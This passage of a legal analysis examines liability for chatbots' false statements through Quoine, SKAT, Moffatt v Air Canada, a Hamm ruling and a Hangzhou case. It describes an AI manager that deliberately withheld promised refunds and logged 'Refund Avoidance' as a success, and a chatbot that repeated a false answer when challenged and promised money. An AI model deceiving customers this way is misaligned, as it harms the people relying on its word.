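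On 13 April Quoine changed some passwords but did not make the matching changes to the program that supplied most of the exchange's orders, so the exchange had fewer orders. On 19 April the exchange's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether might be unable to repay it, so it bought ether on their behalf at the best price available, which was now B2C2's fallback price. In 13 trades B2C2 received about 3,093 bitcoin for 309 ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

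Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake. A contract is void if one side was mistaken about a term and the other side knew it. In Singapore, a court can also set a contract aside if the other side ought to have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably. The court therefore had to decide what a company knows when its software acts while no one is watching, although this was not a deceit case because B2C2 had made no false statement.

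The majority of the court assessed the knowledge of the programmer, Boonen, because both sides had traded through deterministic programs. Such programs always produce the same output from the same input, so the output could be traced to choices that a person had made. The majority considered what Boonen knew from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place, and did not require him to have foreseen this particular breakdown. It asked whether he had set the fallback price with actual or constructive knowledge that only a mistaken person would ever accept it, and had meant to take advantage of that. The trial judge had found that he had not. Boonen mainly wanted to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and he thought a sale at ten bitcoin unlikely. Quoine therefore lost on the contract claim. The majority also held that the customers were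 mistaken only about whether the exchange would work properly, not about a term of the contract.

Jonathan Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge, dissented. He thought the majority's test was nearly impossible to meet, because Boonen would have needed either to foresee the breakdown or to believe that every conceivable sale at ten bitcoin must be a mistake. A court judges a human trader by the state of the market at the time of the trade, and Mance saw no reason to ignore the market just because the parties had used computers, which he called "outworkers, not overlords". He would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. The answer was clear, since B2C2's own email the next morning had the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown". The majority considered this question artificial because both sides had chosen a way of trading in which nobody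 reviewed the terms before a trade was made.

### When the programmer cannot list the outputs

Nobody chose the words "five years" when the washing-machine shop's chatbot misstated the warranty, whereas a person chose the price of ten bitcoin in *Quoine*. The trial judge in that case expected the law to develop further for artificial intelligence that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

The Singapore Court of Appeal said that B2C2's software did what its programmer had told it to do and could not develop its own responses. That is untrue of a trained language model, even with the randomness switched off. This part of the court's description is more useful than its reference to determinism, which is probably not the property that matters. An engineer can set a language model always to pick the most probable next piece of text, and it will then answer the same question in practically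 the same way each time, but the developer still cannot tell what the answer will be without running the model.

The court's point that a programmer need only foresee the type of mistake carries over better, since every developer knows that its model will sometimes get warranties wrong. But for deceit, the developer or the shop would have to disbelieve the answers or not care whether they were true. A shop whose tests show that two warranty answers in a hundred are false can honestly believe that any given answer is probably right, but if sixty in a hundred are false, it can hardly claim to believe any of them. Steering is an even easier case. The developer has chosen the falsehood in general terms, so a court could apply the Singapore rule with little change.

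It is also hard to decide who counts as the programmer. Boonen was a director of B2C2 and wrote its software, so the company knew what he knew. With a shop's chatbot, that knowledge is split between two businesses. The developer's engineers know roughly how often the model makes things up but have never seen the shop's warranty. The shop, which knows its warranty, may not know the model's error rate.

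Mance's test would not close this gap. Any honest shopkeeper who saw the chatbot's answer would recognise at once that it was false. That may justify releasing someone from a bargain that software made by accident, but it is a poor reason to call the shopkeeper a fraud, because under *Derry v Peek* a belief the shopkeeper would have formed on seeing the answer is not enough.

### A tax office that nobody deceived

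In *Skatteforvaltningen v Solo Capital Partners LLP* (2025), the Commercial Court in London dismissed a fraud claim for about £1.4 billion. The Danish tax authority, SKAT, had paid that sum between 2012 and 2015 on 4,170 claims for refunds of dividend tax. Danish companies withhold part of each dividend as tax and send it to SKAT, and some foreign shareholders, such as American pension funds, can claim it back. These refund claims came from "cum-ex" trades, which are share deals agreed on or before the day a company declares a dividend and completed after the date that fixes who receives it. The people named in the refund claims had received payments that matched the dividends, but no Danish company had withheld tax from those payments, so none of the refund claims was valid.

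SKAT argued that the paperwork falsely stated that each claimant had owned shares, received a dividend and had tax withheld from it. Mr Justice Andrew Baker found that for the most part the paperwork did not say this. SKAT's form did not require claimants to certify that they were entitled to a refund, and a person who writes "I claim a refund" is not asserting that the legal conditions for one are met. Some cover letters may have implied that tax had been withheld, which would have been false, but Sven Nielsen, the official who processed well over 90 per cent of the claims, ignored them.

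By 2015 Nielsen was handling 70 or 80 claims a day. He checked that each claim used the right form, that the figures agreed and that the claimant had the right tax status in a country with a suitable treaty. The judge found that SKAT would have paid even if the letters had described the payments as compensation instead of dividends.

*Ctrl+Alt+Deceit* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Dechert, describes SKAT's system as largely automated, although a person, Nielsen, did much of the work. The judge thought the difference unimportant because, in his view, a machine or a clerk who works like one can rely on a statement in the legal sense. Suppose an online form has a box saying "I own these shares", and the software rejects any application that leaves it blank. Whoever designed the form decided in advance to rely on the applicant's answer, and the reliance is complete each time the software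 accepts a ticked box. The judge called this systemic reliance, and it does not require anyone to read the form.

SKAT produced no evidence that anyone had designed its process in this way, and its own records suggested the opposite. In 2006 a French company sought a refund of more than half the tax due on a Danish company's dividend, although another shareholder held 88.2 per cent of the shares. Officials noted that the usual documents could not show whether a claimant was entitled to the money. SKAT did not tighten the form, and later introduced a version that required less information. In 2012 a SKAT employee wrote that he did not dare estimate the losses from unjustified refunds. The judge concluded that SKAT had paid refunds knowing it was not being given the statements it later sued over.

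Exploiting a system therefore differs from deceiving it. Sanjay Shah, the main figure behind the trades, compared SKAT's process to a street sign reading "please help yourself". The judge found Shah dishonest in several ways and rejected his evidence that he had believed the claims were valid, but also found that Shah had not thought the claims contained anything untrue. Deceit requires a false statement that is made to the victim and influences what the victim does, so greed, concealment and a bad conscience are not enough without one.

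Dechert goes too far in concluding that an inadequate system "will be fatal" to a fraud claim. The Commercial Court accepted that a fraudster cannot escape liability by arguing that the victim should have noticed the fraud. An inadequate system can still rely on a statement, as long as the statement affects what the system does. The law may also change, since the Court of Appeal will hear SKAT's appeal in March 2027.

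A shopper who reads "five years" and buys the washing machine has an easier case than SKAT on both points, because the statement is express and a person acted on it. Her case becomes more like SKAT's if an AI assistant shops for her. If she told it to reject any machine with less than three years of cover, the false answer plainly caused the purchase. If she only asked for "a good washing machine", she must show that the warranty affected the choice. Dechert warns that businesses with opaque systems will struggle to prove this. But unlike SKAT, which could not rerun Nielsen's decision, they can have an expert run the same assistant again without the false sentence and see whether it still buys the machine.

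### Ways round the missing mind

Lawyers have proposed several ways to establish scienter when no person knew of the particular false statement. One is to argue that the company was reckless because it put the system in front of customers while knowing that it misled people. This argument may be more likely to succeed under American securities law than under English law. *Can AI Act With Scienter?*, a post on a corporate law blog, quotes a widely used definition of recklessness as "an extreme departure from the standards of ordinary care". The danger of misleading people must be either known to the defendant or so obvious that the defendant must have known of it. The post also discusses whether using AI to draft a company's disclosures to investors could itself be reckless.

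Everybody in the business knows chatbots make mistakes. If that general knowledge were enough, every deployer would commit fraud whenever its chatbot gave a wrong answer, and the line that *Derry v Peek* drew between fraud and negligence would disappear. The argument for fraud works only if the deployer knew something more specific, for example because a manager read and ignored a test report showing that the system usually misstates refund terms.

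A company's position also gets worse if it learns of a particular falsehood and leaves the system running. The Singapore Court of Appeal ruled that knowledge a programmer or operator gains after the program is written counts if that person then lets it run to profit from the other side's mistake. This part of the ruling applies most naturally to chatbots because it does not depend on how the system works. But it rewards companies for not reading their chatbots' conversations. Courts do treat deliberately ignoring the obvious as actual knowledge, but only if the person already suspected something, and a company that never monitored its chatbot may have suspected nothing.

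Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, would instead attribute the system's conduct to the business behind it. They argue that legal intent has never been simply a matter of what someone was thinking. In a well-known American case from 1954, a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm had to honour it even though he said he had been joking. Statutes on electronic contracts bind companies to deals that their software makes without human review, and courts convict corporations, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay therefore see no need to make AI a legal person. They treat it as an agent whose acts the law can assign to a human principal or a company, and they propose factors for deciding when to treat those acts as intentional.

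To show that AI systems behave as if they had purposes, researchers asked an AI agent to build a web server with a login system and sabotaged the work with missing files, permission errors and corrupted settings. In 50 trials, the agent sometimes gave up but never switched to a different goal. The researchers point out that courts often infer purpose from this kind of persistence.

The argument is stronger for contract than for deceit. A contract needs only the outward appearance of agreement, whereas in deceit judges have insisted on what the speaker really believed. An employer is liable for an employee's fraud because the employee has committed one. If the software has no beliefs, there may be no fraud for the company to be liable for. The experiment does not establish the required belief, because persistence shows only that a system keeps working towards a goal. A chatbot that has the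 warranty wrong may repeat "five years" just as persistently without anything in the system registering that the answer is false.

Gervais and Nay also note that courts in corporate criminal cases sometimes combine what several employees know. In the shop, a customer service clerk may know that the chatbot's answer is "five years," while the warranty manager knows that the true figure is one. A court that combined their knowledge could find that the company knew it was misleading people.

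In the tort of deceit, English law has resisted combining one person's knowledge with another's false statement to make a fraud. In *Armstrong v Strain* (1952), an estate agent innocently told a buyer something false about a bungalow. The owner knew about the defects but did not know what the agent was saying, and the Court of Appeal held that there was no fraud. A shop that knows its own warranty terms is in much the same position when its chatbot misstates them. The result would be different if an owner deliberately kept the agent ignorant so that the agent would innocently say false things. A shop that withheld the warranty document from its chatbot because wrong answers increased sales would be open to the same accusation.

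In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose that courts treat an AI system's goals as a proxy for intent, its ability to predict consequences as a proxy for foresight, and its safety features as a proxy for the standard of care. Courts would then use a diagram of causes to trace responsibility back to the developer, the deployer or the user. They compare this with Roman law, which let slaves trade with a fund of money and made their masters liable for the debts, often only up to the value of the fund. They call their approach a legal fiction and do not want AI to have rights or duties of its own.

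Examining an AI system's goals is a sensible way to find evidence. If someone rewarded the system only for sales, with no check on honesty, a court can learn something about the people who built it. But honest shopkeepers also want to sell more washing machines. If the system's goals are only evidence, the claimant must still prove that a person had a guilty mind, but if they replace that proof, the company can be liable for fraud without anyone having been dishonest.

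### Giving up on intent

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that because AI programs do not have intentions as people do, a rule that depends on intention might make the use of AI immune from liability. They would hold AI to objective standards that the law already uses elsewhere, usually some form of reasonableness. The people and companies who design and use the programs, rather than the programs themselves, would be responsible for failing to meet the standard.

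Gervais and Nay criticise this position for underestimating how often the law already constructs or imputes intent. The criticism is a little unfair, since Ayres and Balkin recognise ascribing intent as one of the two basic ways the law deals with entities that have none. Both pairs of scholars want people and companies to bear the liability, but they disagree about whether the law should keep using the word "intent" when assigning it.

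The House of Lords rejected an objective standard for fraud in *Derry v Peek*, so applying one to a chatbot's false answer supports a claim in negligence or under a consumer statute, but not in fraud. That seems right for a hallucination nobody intended. It is less satisfying when a developer deliberately steered the chatbot to give the false answer, because that developer could be liable for the same wrong as one who forgot to test. A court can avoid this by keeping deceit for the few cases in which a person knew the answer was false, which are the cases it was meant for, and applying objective standards to the rest.

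### Why claimants still want fraud

CMS points out that contracts for AI software are often one-sided and may limit or exclude the seller's liability altogether, so a customer with a good complaint may have no claim worth bringing. These terms don't block a fraud claim, which gives the customer a reason to allege deceit even though it is hard to prove. There may be an exception for fraud by an agent. In 2003 the House of Lords left open whether sufficiently clear words could exclude liability for it, and a vendor that described its chatbot as an agent might try to rely on this.

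Damages for fraud are also wider. A negligent defendant pays for the kinds of loss it could have foreseen, while an English court can make a fraudster pay for all the loss flowing directly from the transaction, foreseeable or not. A business that bought an AI system because of a lie might recover its licence fees and the further losses the system caused. American courts can add punitive damages for intentional wrongs.

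These advantages matter less in England when the false statement led the claimant into a contract with the speaker. Since a 1991 Court of Appeal decision, a speaker who cannot prove reasonable grounds for believing the statement, as the Misrepresentation Act 1967 requires, pays damages measured as they would be for fraud. A customer who bought a washing machine from the shop therefore has little reason to prove fraud against it, but she has more reason to do so if she wants to sue the developer, because she has no contract with it.

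CMS expects future claims against AI vendors to rest on implied representations, because knowingly false express statements are hard to find. A vendor that sells a system for legal research, for example, might imply that the system is fit for that work. Investors have used this argument against banks, often without success. In SKAT's case, the Commercial Court judge thought the representations SKAT alleged looked like something its lawyers had constructed afterwards, and he wanted to know why the money had in fact been paid. A vendor's customer would need to show that it understood the implied representation at the time, or at least based its decision on it.

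### The unpaid refund

The hypothetical company in the previous section, whose AI manager promised a $3.50 refund and never sent it, would probably not be liable in deceit for the first few promises. Under the Singapore rule, a court would ask what the writer of the instruction "do whatever it takes" knew. The instruction is careless, but it doesn't show that its writer expected customers to receive false promises.

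The company's position changes when someone reads the model's year-end review, which lists "Refund Avoidance" among its successes. A manager who leaves the system running after that knows what sort of promise it makes and that the company is keeping the money. This does not help customers who received their promises earlier, because knowledge gained later cannot make an earlier statement fraudulent.

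If no manager read the review, the claimant might try to combine what different employees knew. The clerk who read customers' complaints knew that refunds had been promised, and the bookkeeper knew that the business was not paying them. In England, *Armstrong v Strain* would be an obstacle to this argument unless one of them had worked out what was happening.

The remaining evidence is the model's written decision not to send the money. Under Gervais and Nay's approach, a court might treat that decision as the company's intent. It is far better evidence of intent than persistence with a web server, because the text refers to the promise and the choice to break it. Mukherjee and Chang would also examine the goal the owner set and the lack of any safeguard. But a judge who followed *Derry v Peek* strictly would still ask which person had disbelieved the promise, and there may have been no such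 person.

Reliance could be easier to prove if the customer had used software too. A customer acting on her own would have to persuade the court that she stopped chasing the refund because she believed the email. But if her AI assistant automatically closed complaints when it received a promise of payment and otherwise kept them open, the promise would have had the effect that SKAT failed to prove. She would then have a good argument on reliance, although her loss would be only $3.50.

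## The Air Canada chatbot and negligent misrepresentation

A customer who cannot show that anyone meant to mislead usually has a stronger claim in negligence than in fraud. The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay Jake Moffatt C$812.02 because its chatbot had misstated the rules on bereavement fares, which are discounts for people travelling because of a death in the family. Moffatt had no lawyer and never used the words "negligent misrepresentation", but tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated the complaint as a negligent misrepresentation claim. Rivers therefore did not have to ask what anyone at Air Canada knew or intended.

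### Ninety days to apply

Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. It answered that customers who needed to travel immediately, or had already travelled, could get the reduced rate by submitting a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to a page where the airline explained that it did not accept requests after travel was complete. According to the Canadian law firm Lerners, Moffatt did not read that page.

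Moffatt bought a ticket for the next day, and on 16 November bought another to fly home on the 18th. An Air Canada employee had told Moffatt by telephone that the bereavement fare would be about C$380 each way, but there was no evidence that they had discussed applying for it later. Moffatt submitted the form on 17 November and spent months emailing the airline about a refund. In February 2023 Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed out the link, and wrote that the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. Air Canada still refused the refund.

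Air Canada may have owed part of the money under its own rule, because Moffatt applied the day before the flight home, when travel was not yet complete. Rivers did not address this.

### How the tribunal found negligence

Rivers took the elements of negligent misrepresentation from *Queen v. Cognos*, a 1993 decision of the Supreme Court of Canada. In that case, an accountant moved from Calgary to Ottawa for a job after an interviewer misled him about the project he would work on. The court could examine what the interviewer knew and how carefully he had spoken, but Rivers was dealing with a chatbot and had no such person to examine.

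In a single sentence, he found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because it was a service provider and Moffatt was its customer. This reasoning avoids the difficult question in American law of whether a private purchase counts as a business transaction. After the employee's email, there was little dispute that the chatbot's answer was false.

Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for all the information there, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. The airline may have meant only what it literally said, but that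 argument is no better, because companies are ordinarily liable for what their employees and agents tell customers. Sookman (2024), in a commentary also titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes the ruling as an incremental development from earlier law on people's liability for their pre-programmed tools.

The finding of carelessness has the least support. Rivers found that Air Canada "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate", but he did not identify a test it had skipped or a warning it had ignored. The reasons that follow address the airline's argument that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site. That argument is about whether Moffatt should have believed the chatbot, and has little to do with how carefully Air Canada ran it. In practice, the chatbot's wrong answer and the lack of evidence from Air Canada about its precautions were enough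 for a finding of carelessness. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that courts may be moving towards "effectively holding companies strictly liable" for what their website chatbots tell customers.

Rivers found that Moffatt's reliance was reasonable. Air Canada had not explained why its "Bereavement travel" page was more trustworthy than its chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. The chatbot's answer was specific and complete, and a customer would expect a link inside it to lead to more detail, not to the opposite rule, even if people expect a policy page to be more reliable than a chat window. Rivers also accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at short notice at the full fare, and thought the prompt application and the months of emails supported this.

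The airline's last defence was that the terms of its tariff, which sets out its conditions of carriage, protected it. The airline described these terms but did not submit them as evidence, so Rivers rejected the defence as unproven. A company that submits its contract might have more success with this defence.

### The damages

Moffatt asked for C$880. Rivers accepted C$380 as the bereavement fare because Air Canada was best placed to know the true figure and had not given one. He then added the taxes and airport charges that Moffatt would have paid even at the reduced fare. The following sums use his figures, in Canadian dollars.

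| | Vancouver to Toronto | Toronto to Vancouver |
|---|---|---|
| Fare paid | 695.00 | 681.00 |
| Charges and tax on that fare | 99.98 | 164.38 |
| Total paid | 794.98 | 845.38 |
| Bereavement fare | 380.00 | 380.00 |
| Charges and tax on that fare | 84.23 | 125.25 |
| Total at the bereavement fare | 464.23 | 505.25 |
| Difference | 330.75 | 340.13 |

The differences add up to C$670.88, but Rivers awarded C$650.88 because he made two addition errors. He put the reduced cost of the first flight at C$474.23, C$10 too high, and the total Moffatt had paid at C$1,630.36, C$10 too low. Interest of C$36.14 and C$125 in tribunal fees brought the award to C$812.02. Air Canada also wanted credit for a C$200 coupon it had offered, but there was no evidence that Moffatt had accepted it.

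The legal basis of the award is also somewhat weak. If Moffatt would have stayed at home without the false answer, the loss is the price of the tickets minus what the flights were worth. A last-minute flight is arguably worth its ordinary fare, which would make the loss zero. Rivers instead treated the bereavement fare as the market value. This gave Moffatt roughly the deal the chatbot had described, which is how a court would compensate someone for a broken contract. A better justification is that a customer who knew the real rule could have applied before flying and received the discount.

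### What the ruling leaves open

Moffatt's case has received far more attention than its legal weight justifies. The tribunal hears claims of up to C$5,000, and its decisions set no precedent, although FAnews' *Company is liable for Chatbot Miscommunications holds Canadian Tribunal* notes that they may be persuasive in later cases. Rivers decided the dispute from written submissions, under rules that let him consider evidence a court would exclude, and an employee represented the airline. Law360's *Court rejects Air Canada's remarkable denial of liability* reports that Air Canada said it would comply and considered the matter closed. The Canadian Bar Association's National Magazine article *Proving AI's misrepresentation* predicts that the rules on AI and corporate liability "probably won't be written in small claims court".

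The chatbot may not even have used a language model. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how it worked, and Rivers described it only as an automated system that responds to a person's input. Moffatt used it nineteen days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when many customer service chatbots gave prewritten replies. The answer's formatting, with emphasis and a link to the relevant page, would fit that design. If so, an employee or contractor wrote the sentence about 90 days, perhaps from an outdated policy, and the case is about a careless human mistake rather than a hallucination.

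Rivers's view that a chatbot is no different from a fixed page is convincing about whose statement it was, but much less convincing about how much care the company should have taken. A company can proofread every prewritten answer once and know that customers will see exactly those words. It cannot do that with a language model, because the model may answer a question correctly when it is phrased one way and wrongly when it is phrased another.

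The ruling also doesn't settle whether a warning beside the chat window would have changed the result, or whether a customer could sue the company that built the chatbot.

### A German clinic and its invented specialists

Few later rulings address the same problem. DLA Piper had found no similar American decision by June 2026, and Wong notes the lack of English authority on negligent misstatement by a chatbot. A court in Hangzhou, China, ruled for a developer whose chatbot gave a user a false answer. The closest parallel to Moffatt's case is a judgment of 12 May 2026 by the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, which reached the same result on responsibility without citing the Canadian decision.

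Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association, sued Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company whose managing directors are doctors known to the German public as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. In April 2025 someone asked the chatbot on the company's website whether the two were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. It answered yes and offered an appointment. When asked further questions, it called them specialists in "aesthetic medicine" and "aesthetic treatments", which are not recognised specialist titles in Germany. Neither man had completed specialist training.

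Aesthetify told the court that the chatbot worked autonomously, by calculating probabilities, and that the contractor who built it had given it only the company's own web pages, none of which described the two directors as specialists. The association disputed this account, but the judges saw no need to resolve the disagreement. They held that the chatbot's answers were the company's own commercial conduct because it had chosen to use the chatbot and had enough control over it. The company had shown that control by how easily it fixed the problem. After the association complained, the company had the chatbot instructed to respond neutrally to any question containing *Facharzt*, the German word for a specialist doctor, and added a filter that removed the word from answers.

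Aesthetify also argued that the answers could not influence anyone's decisions because people know that chatbots make mistakes. The judges replied that general experience did not show this. They thought that many consumers trust a computer's answer more than a person's because they think machines make fewer mistakes, and that the company would hardly have installed the chatbot if it had expected customers to disbelieve it. The judges cited no survey to support their view of public trust, which may soon be out of date.

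The court banned the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each culpable breach, and ordered the company to pay €260 towards the cost of the association's warning letter. The association did not have to find a patient who had booked a treatment because of the false titles. The decision is not final because the court gave permission to appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

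A 2025 California law, AB 316, bars part of the defence that failed in both cases. A defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the system "autonomously caused the harm". DLA Piper notes that defendants may still bring evidence about causation and foreseeability. A business in Air Canada's position could therefore not argue that the chatbot acted autonomously, but it could still try to show that it had been careful.

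### How much testing would have been enough

The Hamm judgment contains the fullest judicial account of the care required in running a chatbot, although this part of the reasoning did not affect the result. German law did not require the association to prove carelessness, but the judges explained why Aesthetify would have lost even if it had. They reasoned that patients considering cosmetic procedures obviously want to know whether a doctor is a specialist, so the company should have foreseen the question and the risk that the chatbot would hallucinate an answer. Because the problem was easy to fix, the company could reasonably have fixed it before launch. The judges left open whether the result would be different for a user who provokes a false answer with a leading question.

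On this reasoning, Air Canada would have had to test its chatbot on the timing of applications. People usually book bereavement travel in a hurry, so one of their first questions will be whether they can claim the discount afterwards. The chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct rule, so anyone who compared the two before launch would have quickly seen the contradiction.

An airline testing a language model would need to check more than one answer against its policy page. It could ask the chatbot several hundred differently worded questions about bereavement fares and have an employee who knows the policy mark the answers. If it asked 300 questions and found no errors, it could be about 95 per cent confident that the true error rate was below 1 per cent, provided that the test questions resembled those of real customers. With 5,000 such questions a year, as many as 50 people could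 still be given the wrong rule. Where customers spend hundreds of dollars based on a rule, a careful airline might have the software display the policy's own words instead of letting the model phrase the answer.

Precautions of this kind have drawbacks. Aesthetify did employ specialists at some point and advertised them, so a filter that removes the word *Facharzt* also blocks true answers about them. A court applying a negligence standard would have to weigh such drawbacks, and would probably expect fewer precautions from a corner shop than from an airline.

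To persuade a court, Air Canada would need dated test records from before 11 November 2022, a list of the errors it had found and corrected, proof that it repeated the tests whenever the policy or the software changed, and evidence of what it did about complaints. With all of these records, it might well have won the case. Its promise in February 2023 to update the chatbot came too late to count as care towards Moffatt, but it would have mattered a great deal if another customer had received the same answer that March.

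### The same facts in England

An English court would first have to decide whether the chatbot's answer was the airline's statement. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, the group of judges and lawyers cited earlier on negligence, consulted on this and related questions from 14 January to 13 February 2026, according to *AI liability clarified*. On 7 July it published the final text, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. The statement covers only harm that nobody caused deliberately. It has no legal force, but Mills & Reeve expects it to be influential (*FutureProof*, 2026).

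The taskforce agrees with Rivers that a business is normally responsible for the information its website chatbot gives customers. Slaughter and May explain that vicarious liability, which makes employers liable for their employees' wrongs, does not apply here because an AI tool is not a person. Air Canada's comparison of the chatbot with agents and servants would therefore not have helped it.

The taskforce's analysis may not be necessary for a chatbot like the one Moffatt used. CMS's *UKJT consultation* reports that the draft defined AI as "a technology that is autonomous", meaning its outputs are hard to predict, its reasoning is opaque and users have limited control over it. A chatbot that picks from prewritten answers would not fit this description, and a court could treat its answers like text on any other web page.

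Moffatt would then have an advantage over his position under the Canadian tribunal's test, because the Misrepresentation Act 1967 would put the burden of proof on the business, as in the washing-machine example. Section 2(1) requires the business to prove that it "had reasonable ground to believe and did believe" the facts stated, up to the time of the contract. In England, Air Canada would have lost because it said nothing about its precautions, and the tribunal would not have needed to infer carelessness.

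The words "did believe" make the defence harder still. Air Canada cannot have believed that customers could apply after travelling, because its own policy was that they could not. Test records would show at most that it believed its chatbot was usually right, not that it believed this particular answer. Read literally, the section makes a business liable for almost any chatbot answer that contradicts its own policy, however carefully it tested the system. A court might avoid this result by accepting a reasonable general belief in the chatbot's accuracy, but the wording gives little support for doing so. The nearest precedent, *Howard Marine v Ogden* (1978), is also unhelpful to businesses. A manager overstated how much two barges could carry because he remembered a wrong figure from a shipping register. The Court of Appeal held his company liable under the section, since the correct figure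 was in its own documents.

The link to the right page would probably not protect the airline from liability either. English courts have held since *Redgrave v Hurd* (1881) that someone who relied on a misrepresentation does not lose the claim merely because they could have discovered the truth. The airline could ask the court to reduce the damages because Moffatt did not click the link. Enyo Law's *Liability in the age of AI* reports that the taskforce accepts such reductions are possible in principle but thinks they are less likely for a non-commercial user than for a commercial one.

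Consumers may have to take another route, because since 2014 the Act has ruled out damages under section 2 where a consumer has a right to redress for the same conduct under the UK's regulations on unfair trading. Those regulations let a consumer whom a trader had misled into a purchase claim a price reduction without proving fault. They also allowed damages for further loss, unless the trader proved that the problem arose from a mistake or something similar and that it had taken all reasonable precautions. Parliament replaced most of the regulations in 2025 but kept these remedies. A bereaved passenger might therefore recover part of the fare even if the airline had perfect test records. For a small firm that had booked flights for its staff, section 2(1) would remain the main route.

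All these advantages depend on a contract with the business whose chatbot gave the answer. Someone who relies on a chatbot without buying anything from its owner has to prove carelessness in the ordinary way, and bears the loss if the business was careful. Respondents to the consultation asked the taskforce about "liability gaps", including harm from a system that a business had deployed reasonably and without negligence. Someone involved in the statement told the Law Gazette that the UK's strict liability for defective products does not extend to pure software.

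## The Hangzhou ruling on a chatbot's false answer and promise to pay

In December 2025 the Hangzhou Internet Court, which specialises in online disputes, issued China's first judgment on whether a developer must compensate a user for a hallucination. A Chinese developer's chatbot had told a user named Liang something false about a college and then promised him money if it was wrong. The court dismissed Liang's claim. Unlike Air Canada in its case, the developer had given evidence that it had been careful with its chatbot.

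### The false campus and the promise

On 29 June 2025, Liang, whose sibling was applying to college, asked a general-purpose chatbot app about a vocational college in Yunnan, in south-west China. According to Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors*, the app invented a campus that the college does not have. When Liang called it a liar and wrote that there was no such campus, the app repeated its answer and added a promise, which *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay* (Li, 2026) translates as "If the generated content is incorrect, I will compensate you 100,000 yuan". It also suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. It acknowledged the error only after he supplied admissions information from the college's website.

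Liang took the suggestion and sued the developer on 25 July for 9,999 yuan (about $1,400), a tenth of what the app had promised. Chinese courts charge a flat fee of 50 yuan on claims of up to 10,000 yuan, which may explain why he chose that amount. He argued that the false answer had misled him and that the promise entitled him to compensation. The developer replied that the model's words were not its own declaration, that it had taken care, and that Liang had lost nothing.

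The court probably ruled by the middle of December 2025. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), an analysis by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, cites a notice of 29 December in which the court announced that the judgment had already taken effect. Litigants in China normally have 15 days to appeal, and neither side did. Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, instead dates the ruling to January 2026. Most newspapers reported the case only in late January. The full judgment was still not public in February 2026, and published accounts of its reasoning rely on summaries and on interviews with Xiao, who heads the court's cross-border trade division.

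### Why the promise did not bind the developer

Under China's Civil Code, only individuals, legal persons such as companies, and unincorporated organisations can make a declaration of intent, the legal act by which someone takes on an obligation. A chatbot is none of these, so it could not itself owe Liang anything. The harder question was whether the chatbot's promise counted as the developer's.

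The legal newspaper 浙江法治报's *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026) sets out the court's four reasons why the promise did not bind the developer. The AI is not a legal person, so it cannot be the developer's agent, representative or messenger. The developer had not used the model as a tool to make or pass on such a promise. Ordinary social attitudes and business practice did not give Liang reasonable grounds to trust a promise generated at random. No evidence showed that the developer had ever indicated it would be bound by what the model generated.

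The first reason is too broad on its own. A ticket machine is not a legal person either, yet its owner has to honour the tickets it sells, and the Singapore court in *Quoine* enforced trades that no person had looked at. The owner of a ticket machine set it up to make those sales, which is why the court also needed its second reason. The third reason, about reasonable trust, seems to matter most, because Judge Xiao uses it to limit the ruling. Xiao told Huanqiu, a Chinese news site, that an AI customer service agent's statements may still bind the provider, since users in that setting can reasonably rely on them.

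Some people do trust a general assistant's promises. Sixth Tone mentions a Chinese security guard whose chatbot offered to sign his poetry for 100,000 yuan and proposed a date for the signing, which never happened. One user's trust does not show that such trust is reasonable, but the published accounts cite no evidence of what ordinary users believe.

American law would approach the question through apparent authority. If a business's own conduct leads a customer reasonably to believe that someone may act for it, the business is bound even if it never gave permission. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* argues that courts should apply such established agency principles to customer service chatbots. It cites a 2026 Reddit post about a chat assistant that made up an 80 per cent discount, after which the customer placed an order worth more than £8,000. The shop had put the assistant there to deal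 with customers, which supports the customer's claim. But an 80 per cent discount, unlike a five-year warranty on a washing machine, might also warn a buyer that there has been an error, which would let the shop plead mistake, as Quoine did.

Liang had a weaker case than either of these customers. The developer offered its app as a tool for writing and finding information, and did nothing to suggest that the app could settle complaints. The promised sum was also absurdly large for a mistake about a campus.

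### The duties the court applied

Without the promise, Liang had to show that the developer had committed a tort by giving him false information. The court first decided that the app was a service, not a product. A producer is liable for harm caused by a defective product even if the producer was careful, while a service provider is generally liable only if it was at fault. The court followed China's 2023 interim rules, which describe generative AI as a service. It added that a general-purpose chatbot has no specific use on which to base a workable quality standard, that information is not usually highly dangerous in itself, and that a provider cannot sufficiently foresee or control what the model will generate.

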